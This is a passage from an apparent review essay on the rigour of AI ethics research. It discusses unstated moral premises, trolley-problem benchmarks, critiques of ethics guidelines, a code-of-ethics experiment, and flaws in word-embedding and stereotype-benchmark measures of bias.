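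Some philosophers make a similar complaint about the public debate and blame the problem partly on the absence of philosophers. Zimmermann and Zevenbergen, in a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describe seven "traps". One is treating ethics as the same thing as fairness. Someone who does this might conclude that a system is acceptable because it treats two groups equally, without asking whether it invades everyone's privacy equally. Another is assuming that a trade-off that is right in one setting will be right elsewhere. Each argument depends on a premise that looks doubtful once stated. Zimmermann and Zevenbergen say they deliberately exaggerated the traps and that not everyone in the debate falls into them.

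There seems to be no good estimate of how often research papers leave out a disputed moral premise. Bakiner's finding that few articles mention a philosophical tradition doesn't provide one, since an author can defend a moral premise without naming a tradition. Blackman and Veerapen looked at 34 peer-reviewed publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They had excluded papers that asserted an advantage or disadvantage without arguing for it, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common such papers are. Even among the papers with arguments, they found that many defenders of explainability confused opaque AI with AI that makes decisions on its own, although a doctor can consult an opaque system and still make the decision.

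Counting would also require some agreement on what to count. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (2023) reviews 44 publications without grading them, because there is no universally accepted standard for judging the quality of ethical reasons. Two readers could still do a simpler count without agreeing on whether a paper's main moral premise is true. They could record whether the paper states that premise, whether its conclusion follows from its premises and whether it answers an obvious objection.

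### Novices and ideals

In *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, Estrada suggests a reason why moral premises might go missing. Newcomers keep arriving from different disciplines and the technology keeps changing, so nearly everyone at a conference is a novice in some part of the discussion, which Estrada calls "persistent novicehood". Words like "fairness" help scholars from different backgrounds work together. They can easily agree that fairness is a virtue and look for a way to implement it without first agreeing on what it requires in a range of real cases, which is much harder.

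Estrada connects this with what the philosopher Charles Mills called ideal theory, a way of thinking about justice that concentrates on idealised people and institutions and neglects actual ones. For example, a definition of fairness for a lending program may assume that applicants had equal opportunities to build up savings. If many did not, the definition is little help in working out what the bank owes them, even if its mathematics is flawless. Estrada builds on a study in which Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton found such problems in the literature on fair algorithms, and suspects that similar ones affect work on transparency, accountability and autonomous vehicles.

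Estrada gives a plausible account of how people can agree on a word and miss a disagreement about what it means. But Estrada supports it with personal experience of conferences, and the one detailed study it draws on concerns fairness. Estrada proposes starting with the conditions in which people use AI, but this approach still needs moral premises. Calling a bank's lending unjust, and not only unequal, requires some view of what the bank should have done. Estrada acknowledges, following Fazelpour and Lipton, that attention to facts is not sufficient.

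The opposite complaint is that philosophers speculate about AI without knowing enough about the technology. On this view, they write about conscious machines, robot rights and runaway trolleys because these subjects require little technical knowledge. A bolder version of the complaint is that computer scientists often make better ethicists than the ethicists do, because they can improve fairness and privacy by technical means. The evidence for this is anecdotal, as it is for Clark's complaint. Estrada has met scholars who admit they have little insight into the algorithms they discuss, but has more often met AI developers with no real background in ethics who talk at length about ethical questions.

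Ignorance of either the technology or moral philosophy can ruin an argument. An ethicist who believes that nobody can find out anything about how a neural network works starts from a false premise. An engineer who can make a program satisfy a definition of fairness may have no reason for choosing that definition over another. A speculative argument, such as one about what we would owe to a conscious robot, can be valid even if no such robots exist. It becomes careless if the author forgets that consciousness was an assumption and draws conclusions about the robots we have.

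### Moral dilemmas as tests

AI researchers who borrow from philosophy can also misunderstand what they borrow. In *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) examine the use of moral dilemmas to test whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark in AI research is a set of data and a way of scoring systems against it. For a system that recognises animals, the data might be photographs with labels, and the score might be the percentage of photographs that the system labels correctly.

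In the best-known dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a footbridge into its path. Both actions kill one person to save five, yet most people say they would divert the trolley but would not push the person. Philosophers compare the two cases to find out what makes the difference. If only the number of deaths mattered, pushing would be as acceptable as diverting, so anyone who thinks it isn't needs another principle.

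Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem while writing about abortion. She used it to examine a principle that applies to both subjects, not to establish what trolley drivers should do. The principle is easier to examine in the trolley case because people are less likely to have fixed opinions about trolleys.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab turned such dilemmas into an online game called the Moral Machine. Players chose whom a self-driving car should spare in accidents where someone was bound to die. The choices included humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old, people crossing legally or jaywalkers, and people of higher or lower social status. A developer could use the answers as a benchmark by scoring a car's software on how often it agrees with the majority.

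LaCroix and Luccioni object that the answers show only what players say they want. Written out, the argument for the benchmark would be:

1. Most players think that the car should spare the younger person.
2. Therefore the car should spare the younger person.

The missing premise is that cars should do what most players think they should do. In *Thinking about ‘ethics’ in the ethics of AI*, Wong and Simon (2020) criticise the same assumption, that the popular answer is the ethical one. They also object that the game leaves out the social background and personal stories of real accidents, which may matter to a moral judgement.

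LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge that the researchers who reported the experiment presented its results as purely descriptive. But several of those researchers also used the data in a separate proposal for a voting-based system for ethical decisions, which needs a premise about what cars should do. One could defend such a premise by arguing that self-driving cars expose everybody to risk, that people reasonably disagree about how to share it, and that a vote is a fair way to settle such disagreements. This is a respectable argument from democratic theory, but it would require a sample of the people at risk, not of those who chose to play an online game. It would also need limits, because if most voters wanted cars to spare rich people before poor people, many of us would think the vote should not decide the matter.

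Another objection is that dilemmas make poor test questions because they are meant to have no agreed answer. Vivek Nallur nevertheless proposed using them as a benchmark in an October 2020 special issue of *Science and Engineering Ethics*. In the same issue, Veljko Dubljević suggested that self-driving cars could combine separate judgements about the agent, the deed and the consequences. This model is meant to explain how people judge actions, so the claim that a car should judge the same way needs a separate defence.

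LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark for ethics is possible. They say that a benchmark needs correct answers, and that anyone who builds one therefore assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Philosophers dispute this view. Some hold that moral statements express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others that they are all false.

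It is fair to ask benchmark designers to defend this assumption. But if doubts about moral facts were enough to rule out benchmarks, they would also threaten every other moral conclusion in AI ethics, including LaCroix and Luccioni's own warning that companies might use high scores to win undeserved trust in their products. Many philosophers who reject moral realism still think some moral arguments are better than others, and they could evaluate a machine's answers on the same basis.

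LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that a benchmark would fail even if there were moral facts, because an AI system will meet rare situations that no set of test questions covers. This is a serious limitation, but driving tests have it too. A learner who passes may still make a terrible decision on an icy bridge, and the test is still worth having because it keeps some dangerous drivers off the road. Similarly, a test made up of clear cases, such as whether a care robot may steal from a patient, could identify some badly behaved systems, though passing it would not show that a system is ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to speak of "values", because developers then have to say whose values they mean. That would make the label on such a test more accurate, but someone would still have to argue for choosing those values.

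### Reasoning from cases

A paper can defend a moral premise without a complete moral theory. Nobody could meet a demand for one, because philosophers have argued about such theories for more than two thousand years without agreeing. Applied ethics can instead use casuistry, which starts with cases whose answer is clear and works towards the difficult ones by comparing them.

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin saw something similar in the 1970s, when they worked with an American national commission on the ethics of research on human subjects. Its members had different religious and professional backgrounds and did not share a moral theory. They usually agreed on what to do in a particular kind of case but disagreed about the principles behind their decisions.

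This method can supply the missing premise in an argument about opacity. Most people accept that a doctor may prescribe lithium, whose mechanism is uncertain, because trials have shown that it helps and the patient can refuse it. But most would not accept a judge who sent someone to prison without giving reasons, even if the judge's decisions had a good record. A system that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to check resembles lithium, while one that decides who gets the last intensive care bed is closer to the judge, since it decides between people's claims and the loser cannot opt out. Without relying on a complete moral theory, these comparisons support the principle that people who lose out in a decision between competing claims are entitled to reasons they can challenge.

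Casuistry lets an author influence the answer by choosing convenient comparisons, and a group may agree on a case because its members share a prejudice. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal accused the Catholic casuists of finding an excuse for almost anything. The remedy is to look for cases that support the opposite conclusion. Someone who compares the bed-allocation system to a judge should also consider a lottery, which many people find fair even though it gives the losers no reasons about themselves. The comparison suggests that the losers may not need reasons if everyone had an equal chance. An opaque rating system doesn't give people an equal chance, so the principle still holds in a slightly narrower form.

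Research on medical AI gives some support to this approach. *Ethical and social considerations of applying artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025), a literature review, finds that five general principles fail to capture the variety of problems that arise in particular settings, and recommends more studies of real applications. Such studies give ethicists better cases to compare, but they don't establish what anyone should do about those applications.

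Moral argument is worthwhile even when disagreement persists. Zimmermann and Zevenbergen observe that people who cannot find one right answer can often still identify some options as clearly wrong and others as better. The discussion of opacity, for example, ruled out the principle that doctors should never use anything nobody can explain, though it left open how much explanation medicine needs.

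### Some careful arguments

London's article shows that AI ethics can meet the standard its critics set. London rejects a blanket requirement that medical AI be explainable, which leaves room for the requirement in some cases. In place of explanations, London argues that developers should specify what a system is for, test it on data from varied settings, compare it with existing care in trials and keep checking it once doctors are using it. London also considers accountability and freedom from arbitrary power as well as accuracy, so readers who care more about the first two can see where to disagree.

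When patients cannot make their own medical decisions, doctors usually ask the family. Ryan Hubbard and Jake Greenblum argued in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2020 that doctors should instead follow an AI system if it predicts what the patient would want better than the family does. They propose training the system on the choices of patients who can decide for themselves.

The moral premise, that whoever decides for a patient should try to choose what the patient would have chosen, is easy to find and therefore easy to challenge. Some people would want their spouse to decide even if a computer would guess their wishes more accurately, because they care about who makes the decision as well as what it is. The factual premise, that the system predicts better, needs separate evidence. Only one of the 44 publications in the 2023 review of AI in clinical ethics, which covers similar proposals,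 was based on empirical research, so this literature alone is unlikely to provide that evidence.

Jilles Smids's contribution to the October 2020 special issue is a good example of criticism because it shows that John Danaher's view of robots' moral status depends on a premise that undermines that view. Danaher had argued that if a robot consistently behaves like a being that matters morally, we should treat it as one. Smids replies that behaviour is important because it is evidence of something else, such as the ability to feel pain. Nearly all the animals we care about breathe, but nobody would refuse to consider a robot's interests because it doesn't breathe, since breathing is poor evidence of whether a robot can suffer. To choose which behaviours count, we have to rely on a view about which mental abilities matter. But a robot's design may also be evidence of those abilities, so there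 is no reason to look only at behaviour.

The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* summarises work by Pierce and colleagues that makes progress on opacity by distinguishing between current and future patients, who might both benefit from an explanation. They argue that an accurate system serves current patients well enough, and that the best reason to want a causal explanation is that it could improve the care of future patients. On this view, a hospital could use an opaque system now while researchers investigate how it works. The distinction does not cover a patient who has lost a bed to someone else and wants to know why, but it shows that "patients need explanations" can be true of one group but not another.

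Blackman and Veerapen are similarly precise about how requiring explainability can limit performance. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all possible algorithms, so the best explainable one can match the best overall but cannot outperform it. They recognise that this claim is about whole classes of algorithms, and that a particular explainable system may outperform a particular opaque one. A hospital has to choose among existing systems, and if the most accurate one is explainable, it does not have to trade accuracy for explainability.

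## Whether useless principles show a lack of rigour

The best-known complaint about AI ethics concerns ethics guidelines, not research papers. Critics say the published lists of principles are too vague to follow and have changed nothing. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) refers to at least 84 such lists.

Even if the complaint is correct, it may not show a lack of rigour, because vagueness and lack of effect are different faults. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is precise even if every driver ignores it, and a sign saying "Drive carefully" might slow some people down even though it is vague.

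### Meaningless, isolated and toothless

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, makes three claims about principles. The first is that they are meaningless. One principle in a declaration from Montreal is that AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. Computing helps people communicate and trade, but its carbon emissions harm other creatures, and the principle gives no way to weigh those benefits against the harm. Munn adds that a company can define a principle's terms to fit the product it already has. AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* similarly argues that two companies can both promise fairness while doing conflicting things.

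Munn's second claim is that principles are isolated, because developers work in an industry that largely ignores ethics and studied at universities that barely teach it. Munn supports this partly with a survey of more than 200 women with long careers in Silicon Valley, 60 per cent of whom reported unwanted sexual advances. That is a serious finding about how companies treat their staff, but it is little evidence of what a developer does with a principle on privacy. A study of 12 Australian curricula is more relevant. It found that courses covered professional conduct and neglected wider social aims.

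The third claim is that principles are toothless because breaking them has no consequences. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave the council no power to stop a project.

Only the claim about meaning bears directly on rigour. The other two claims are about companies, universities and the law. Munn says he is using "ethics" narrowly, to mean a set of moral principles, so his title suggests a broader criticism than he makes. Most research on AI ethics, including Munn's own article, is not a list of principles.

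Some of the guidelines came from researchers, though. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 of the main ones and classed nine as coming from science and eight from industry. If the nine from science are vague, academics are partly to blame.

Munn would prefer people to work on "AI justice", which looks at power and oppression, or on narrower tasks such as auditing systems and documenting where their data came from. The narrower tasks are not vague, because an outsider can check whether anyone has done them. "Justice" is vague, though, and Munn lists it among the contested terms. He also calls the guidelines dangerous because they take money and people away from better work. This assumes that the total amount of money and people is fixed, and he gives no figures for how much the guidelines cost or where the money would otherwise have gone.

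### What medicine has

Many of the AI lists resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respect the patient's autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. The medical principles are hardly more precise than the AI versions, yet they have strongly influenced medicine. Mittelstadt attributes this to four things that medicine has and AI development lacks.

Doctors have a common aim, the health of the patient, and a legal duty to act in the patient's interest, while developers in private companies owe their main duty to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of deciding what a good doctor is, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research followed the Tuskegee study of men with syphilis. Medicine has tested methods for getting from a principle to a decision, such as ethics committees and detailed codes,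 so doctors seldom need to consult the principles themselves. Finally, a patient can sue a negligent doctor and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence, but a programmer expelled from a computing association can carry on programming.

Most of these differences concern institutions, but the one about methods also involves reasoning. Mittelstadt points out that agreement on a principle does not extend to the rules people derive from it. Even if all 84 groups agree that AI should be fair, their agreement does not support any particular measure of fairness, because each group may have had a different one in mind. A researcher who cites the consensus to justify a chosen measure therefore makes a reasoning error, whether or not any company ever uses the measure.

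The comparison is a little unfair to AI because medicine had much longer to develop. The American Medical Association's first code, published in 1847, a century before the Nuremberg Code, said little about patients' autonomy. Most AI guidelines were only a few years old when Mittelstadt wrote. But time alone won't produce a licensing system, and Mittelstadt recommends first licensing developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

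### Ethics in place of law

In *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, Rességuier and Rodrigues (2020) object to using ethics as a substitute for law. They argue that the focus on principles leaves ethics open to manipulation, especially by industry. A company can point to its principles to argue that it needs no regulation, which is one form of ethics washing.

Munn cites them to support the claim that principles are toothless, but they mean something different by teeth. They say ethics already has powerful teeth that people working on AI barely use. According to the ethicist Pär Segerdahl, who summarised the article, they want ethics to keep renewing our ability to notice what is new, such as a new way for governments to monitor people or a new kind of dependence on machines. They think treating ethics as a soft form of law hinders this. Nesta's *AI ethics and the limits of code(s)* likewise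 rejects the idea that ethics consists of deducing conclusions from principles.

On this view, criticising ethics for lacking penalties is a mistake. An engineer who correctly reports that a bridge is unsafe has done rigorous work even if the council leaves the bridge open. The council is at fault, and the remedy is a law requiring it to act. But the alternative that Rességuier and Rodrigues propose needs standards too. Someone who claims to have noticed a new danger may be imagining it, so readers need evidence and argument to judge the claim.

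### An experiment with a code of ethics

Critics are more confident that principles have no effect than the evidence warrants. Hagendorff asks whether guidelines influence decisions and answers "No, most often not", but says that his article approaches the question from a theoretical perspective. The experiment critics cite most is McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill's *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) is a professional body, and its code covers computing in general.

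The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked them to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half were told only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others were told that it was based on the ACM code of ethics, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then read eleven scenarios, based mostly on real questions from an online forum for programmers, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". In one scenario, a developer who wants to keep working on confidential material can either copy it to a personal hard drive or stay late at the office.

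McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any scenario, among either students or professionals. They also checked whether students had simply ignored the code, and leaving out the two who seemed not to have looked at it properly did not change the result.

This is reasonable evidence that showing people a code once does not have a large effect on what they say they would do. It is much weaker evidence that codes are useless, for several reasons:

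- The groups were small. In the scenario about collecting users' data, 52 per cent of the students who saw the code chose the second action, against 35 per cent of those who did not. Among professionals the figures were 59 and 46 per cent. With eleven scenarios to pick from, such gaps may well be chance, but a study of this size would often miss a real effect just as big.
- Some scenarios left little room for improvement. In the one about the hard drive, 32 of the 34 students without the code already chose to stay late.
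- The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, and some of its members probably knew the code already.
- The answers were intentions. Nobody observed the participants at work.

Munn says the experiment showed that developers "did not alter their established ways of working". The experiment did not measure their ways of working, so it could not have shown this. Munn's summary is a clearer lapse in rigour than anything in the experiment. The experimenters write only that they found no evidence of an influence, and they warn that their sample was limited and that they measured intentions.

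Munn also cites interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies, where every respondent said their AI development did not take ethics into account. These interviews are closer to real practice, but their answers depend partly on what respondents understood by "ethics". The same developers did consider whether their systems could cause physical harm.

Studies outside software have more mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two that found no significant effect. A meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) cited by Mittelstadt may explain the difference. It found no detectable effect from merely having a code, but it did find an effect when organisations enforced the code and made it part of their culture. On that evidence, the lack of enforcement Munn describes matters more than the wording of the principles.

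A result of the experiment that gets less attention involved a scenario resembling the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. None of the nineteen students who recognised the story said they would write such software. The other students were more willing to. The researchers suggest that news stories might influence developers where codes do not, but they did not control which students knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

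### Two defences of principles

In a reply to Munn, Lundgren accepts that many guidelines are vague but accuses Munn of picking bad examples. One set of guidelines has more than 70 requirements in addition to its principles. Under these guidelines, developers should balance explainability against performance according to the setting. For example, accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explainability more in policing. Lundgren thinks a guideline is adequate if a non-expert can tell whether a developer has met it, even if it doesn't contain a technical design.

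These requirements are an improvement, but they don't always pass Lundgren's own test. Two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a hospital had balanced accuracy and explainability "appropriately", though they could agree more readily on whether it had made a choice, written it down and published it. Lundgren also relies heavily on one set of guidelines, so the reply shows that good guidelines exist but not how common they are.

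Lundgren also argues that a broad word can be useful. Some measures of fairness cannot be satisfied together, so a guideline may name the general value and require each developer to choose a measure and state which one they chose. This is a good defence of vagueness in a principle, provided that somebody makes the choice.

Lundgren says that the guidelines are not to blame for a lack of enforcement and that other institutions can enforce them. One example is the CE mark, which manufacturers use to certify that their own products meet European standards. This example supports Mittelstadt's position at least as much as Lundgren's, because European law requires the mark on many products and authorities can act against firms that misuse it.

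Seger argues that principles, besides being a starting point for more specific rules, influence a profession's culture and how its members think. Doctors once assumed that "doctor knows best". The broad principle of respect for autonomy helped to change that, and a doctor who believes in it will try to make sure a patient understands an operation instead of just collecting a signature. Seger hopes that words such as "inclusivity" could do the same for developers who now think mainly about efficiency and scale, and wants principles to support regulation rather than replace it.

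McNamara's experiment does not count against this, because a culture takes longer to change than people take to complete a questionnaire. The medical example doesn't establish it either. Doctors were also responding to scandals, new laws and the risk of being sued, so it is hard to know how much the principle contributed. Seger adds that for this purpose it hardly matters how exactly people define the principles, as long as they keep discussing them. That may be true of a slogan for a profession, but a researcher needs exact definitions to say what a study measured.

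### From principles to law and company practice

Some principles have influenced legislation since these arguments began. Anna Jobin, who led a survey of 84 guidelines, told Tech Monitor that soft law comes before hard law with new technologies because it is much faster to make. *A criticism of AI ethics guidelines* (Héder, 2020) gives the steam boiler as a precedent. American engineers drew up rules for boilers in 1884 to prevent explosions, and the rules became law in 1907. Héder expected the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines to feed into legislation in a similar way, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to them.

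Much of AI ethics has no unit in which to state a requirement, as a boiler code can state a maximum pressure in pounds per square inch. Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, finds that building ethical principles into a system's design still lacks enforceability, and contrasts this with building in legal protection. Resseguier and Ufert (2024), in *AI research ethics is in its infancy*, see promise in research ethics committees, one of the institutions that Mittelstadt credits with making principles work in medicine.

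Companies have also changed some of their procedures. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes how developers have turned principles into risk assessments, benchmarks and incident reports, though a gap between principle and practice remains. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work in the industry and finds both meaningful progress and persistent problems. Both conclusions conflict with the claim that principles have changed nothing, although companies may also have adopted new procedures in response to customers, lawsuits or regulators.

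The fact that people follow a principle does not show that a guideline influenced them. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) looks for Australia's eight AI ethics principles in the instructions that programmers write for AI coding agents. It counts any instruction whose content matches a principle, whatever the reason for writing it, and acknowledges that some matches may simply reflect good software engineering. For example, a programmer who tells an agent to keep passwords out of public code may never have heard of the Australian principles.

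Some people still hold the pessimistic view, sometimes on old evidence. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) says there is little evidence that ethics frameworks have meaningfully changed the design of AI systems, and cites Mittelstadt's 2019 article for this. Mittelstadt reviewed guidelines and research on other professions but did not measure the design of AI systems, and his article could not cover what companies did in the following six years. The 2025 paper has better evidence in the surveys it cites, in which developers say they understand some of the ethical issues but are under pressure to put performance first.

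Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, blame abstract language and a lack of practical guidance for the slow uptake. They designed a free tool with people from industry and tried it in the American self-driving car business. This explanation calls for a different remedy from the one about pressure. Clearer guidelines help developers who want to follow them but can't see how, and do little for those whose managers want the product finished quickly.

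### Two meanings of transparency

Transparency is the most popular principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 guidelines in Jobin's survey, which counts related ideas under the same heading. Hagendorff separates some of these ideas and finds "transparency, openness" in 16 of 22 guidelines but "explainability, interpretability" in only 10.

The difference matters when someone has to act on the principle. Imagine a city council choosing software to rank applicants for public housing. One system is a neural network whose code, training data and internal numbers are all public, but nobody can explain in ordinary language why a particular family came 412th. The other system's owner keeps its code secret, but sends each family an accurate letter listing the facts that counted most and what would have moved the family up the list.

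The council should choose the neural network if transparency means that outsiders can inspect the whole system, but the company's system if it means that applicants can understand the decision about them. Either definition is precise enough to rule out one of the systems. With only a guideline to "be transparent", the council could buy either one and claim to have complied.

This vagueness is a fault of conceptual rigour, and a researcher can correct it by saying which kind of transparency they mean and defending the choice. The council might then adopt the second definition, buy the company's system and never post the letters. Refining the definition further would not help the families, who would need an auditor to check whether the letters went out, or a court that can order the council to send them.

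## Whether empirical studies are careful: measuring bias and checking references

It is hard to check whether software is biased, because researchers first have to decide what to measure. Critics say that empirical studies in AI ethics often measure one thing and report another, and that reviewers who should catch this accept the papers.

Much of the evidence comes from research on bias in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. The main issue is construct validity, which is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure (the construct). For example, the number of books in a house is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much the owner reads if most of them came from a relative.

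### Doctors, nurses and word analogies

A classic example of bias in AI comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, often 300 of them. A program calculates the numbers based on which words occur together in a large collection of text, so words with similar uses get similar lists.

Differences between the lists can also represent meaning. Suppose each word had only two numbers, one for royalty and one for gender, with "man" at (0, 1), "woman" at (0, −1), "king" at (5, 1) and "queen" at (5, −1). Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (5, −1), which is "queen", the answer to "man is to king as woman is to what?"

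In a real embedding no single number stands for gender, and the sum rarely lands exactly on a word. The standard method therefore gives every word *d* in the vocabulary a score:

cos(*d*, woman) − cos(*d*, man) + cos(*d*, king)

The answer is the word with the highest score. Here "cos" measures how closely two lists, treated as arrows, point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

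Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried such puzzles on an embedding trained on Google News articles. It completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse". They also had a program generate 150 pairs of words that differ in roughly the way "she" differs from "he", and asked ten crowd workers to rate each pair. At least five workers rated 29 pairs as stereotyped, including "sewing" and "carpentry", and 72 as appropriate, including "queen" and "king".

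Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out a problem with the code. The usual programs for solving analogies never return a word that is already in the question. They could not answer "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" even if the embedding were completely free of bias. The answers changed when Nissim and colleagues removed this rule:

| Question | Answer with the rule | Answer without it |
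|---|---|---|
| Man is to king as woman is to… | queen | king |
| Man is to doctor as woman is to… | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to… | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to… | homemaker | computer programmer |

The rule made sense for the puzzles it was written for, which nearly always have four different words. It became misleading when people asked questions whose unbiased answer might repeat a word.

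Without the rule, the method also gets kings and queens wrong, as the first row of the table shows. Its accuracy on a standard set of factual analogies falls from 74 to 21 per cent, mostly because it repeats the second word. It might well return "doctor" even if the embedding strongly linked medicine with men, so that answer doesn't show that the embedding was unbiased about doctors. The puzzle is therefore a poor test of bias with or without the rule.

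Bolukbasi and colleagues' own formula, which generated the 150 pairs, doesn't settle the matter either. It still matches "doctor" with "nurse" for "he" and "she" after Nissim and colleagues remove the restrictions, but its score depends on the difference between the two words, so "doctor" paired with "doctor" scores zero.

The answers from this formula also depend on settings that have no obviously correct value. With the original settings, which keep only the 50,000 most frequent words, "man is to doctor as woman is to" gives "midwife". With 100,000 words it gives "gynecologist", which the original settings narrowly excluded because it is the 51,839th most frequent word. A slightly stricter limit on how far apart the paired words may be gives "nurse", and a still stricter one gives "doctors". "Gynecologist" is itself hard to interpret, since it may reflect the sex of the patients rather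 than that of the doctors.

Nissim and colleagues found a worse error in a paper by Manzini and colleagues, which appeared in the proceedings of a major NLP conference. The paper reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" as evidence of racial bias. Manzini and colleagues had accidentally entered the words in the wrong order, so they had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They could still find examples that looked racist because they chose from a list of high-scoring answers instead of always taking the first. They corrected the mistake in later versions, but a method that seems to confirm a hypothesis even when someone runs it backwards is not testing that hypothesis.

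None of this shows that embeddings are unbiased, and Nissim and colleagues insist that they do contain human biases. Bolukbasi and colleagues also present evidence that does not depend on analogies. They measured how far each occupation lay towards "she" or "he" and compared this with crowd workers' opinions about which jobs are stereotypically female or male. The correlation was 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is fairly good evidence that the embedding reflects common stereotypes.

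Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a search engine that ranks John's web page above Mary's when someone looks for a computer science student. The example is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that the word embedding they studied harmed anyone.

### What bias papers set out to measure

Many other papers also fail to connect a pattern in a system to a harm to a person. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in NLP, which they found by searching the field's main archive and following citations. They compared each paper's stated reasons for studying bias with what it measured or tried to fix.

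They distinguish two kinds of harm. An allocational harm occurs when a system distributes something valuable unfairly, such as jobs or credit. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or ignores its existence. Thirty of the papers (21 per cent) gave allocational harms as a reason for their research, but only four of the 146 proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Typically, a paper would warn that biased embeddings might affect the screening of job applications, but then study only the embeddings.

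This is not always a mistake. A toxicologist who worries about cancer may reasonably study what a chemical does to cells in a dish, because someone has to investigate the early links in the causal chain. But the toxicologist should not report that the chemical causes cancer in people until someone has checked the later links. Similarly, a paper can be careful if it claims only to have found stereotypes in embeddings. Blodgett and colleagues add that stereotyping is a harm in its own right, so researchers who study it don't need to justify their work with an imagined hiring program.

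The survey also found that 16 per cent of the papers gave only vague reasons or none, and that 32 per cent showed no apparent moral concern. These figures are the nearest thing to a count of missing moral premises in AI ethics, although they cover only one kind of paper. Some of the 32 per cent may not have needed a moral premise. One example is a paper on improving machine translation, which gave as its reasons that the translations were better for sentences about men and contained identifiable errors. Accuracy is a good reason to correct an error. Authors need a moral premise when they call a difference "bias" and imply that it is wrong, since some differences between groups are harmless.

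Researchers can also use the same term for different things, so two papers could report opposite results about "racial bias" and both be correct. Blodgett and colleagues found papers that used the term for embeddings in which African American names lay closer to unpleasant words, and others that used it for software that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first concerns how a system represents people, while the second could lead a website to delete what they write.

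### Norwegian salmon

A year later, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) audited four benchmarks that measure stereotyping in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. The benchmarks consist of pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. On StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a language model counts as biased if it tends to assign a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence. On WinoBias and Winogender, a system has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and it counts as biased if it does better when the person's job fits the stereotype for their gender.

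The title comes from a StereoSet test on race. The test starts with the sentence "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon." The model then chooses between two sentences about an exchange student, one in which the student starred in art shows and plays and one in which the student starred in the football team. Norwegian is a nationality, not a race, the salmon has nothing to do with the student, and it is unclear what stereotype the choice is supposed to reveal.

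Four of the auditors each read tests from all the benchmarks and agreed on a list of problems to look for. They then labelled random samples of 100 tests, or all 120 sentence templates for Winogender. The table gives their estimates of the share with no problems and the share with nothing worse than a basic slip, such as a typing error or an inconsistent tense.

| Benchmark | No problems found | Only basic slips or none |
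|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, blanks within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choice of next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, pronouns that need world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, pronouns that need only grammar | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Basic slips explain little of the result. The left column counts a test as faulty even if its only fault is a missing comma, which could exaggerate the trouble. The other column ignores all such slips, yet the score for CrowS-Pairs rises only from 3 to 7 per cent, so most of its tests have more serious problems. One compares a Scottish horse with an American one. Another changes "stubborn like an Italian" to "stubborn like a spoiled brat", which replaces a nationality with an insult.

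Averaging over hundreds or thousands of tests doesn't make up for every fault in these benchmarks. It reduces the effect of random faults, but not of faults that push the score in the same direction, and it doesn't help when the tests concern different things. An average of answers about horses, salmon and Italians can be very stable and still not measure racism.

The audit is limited because the auditors devised the list of problems they applied, and they did not measure how much each problem changes a model's score. They also say they checked whether each benchmark defined stereotyping clearly, without holding them all to one definition. Their results are good evidence that the scores are hard to interpret, but they do not show which models are biased.

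### Whether bias tests predict behaviour

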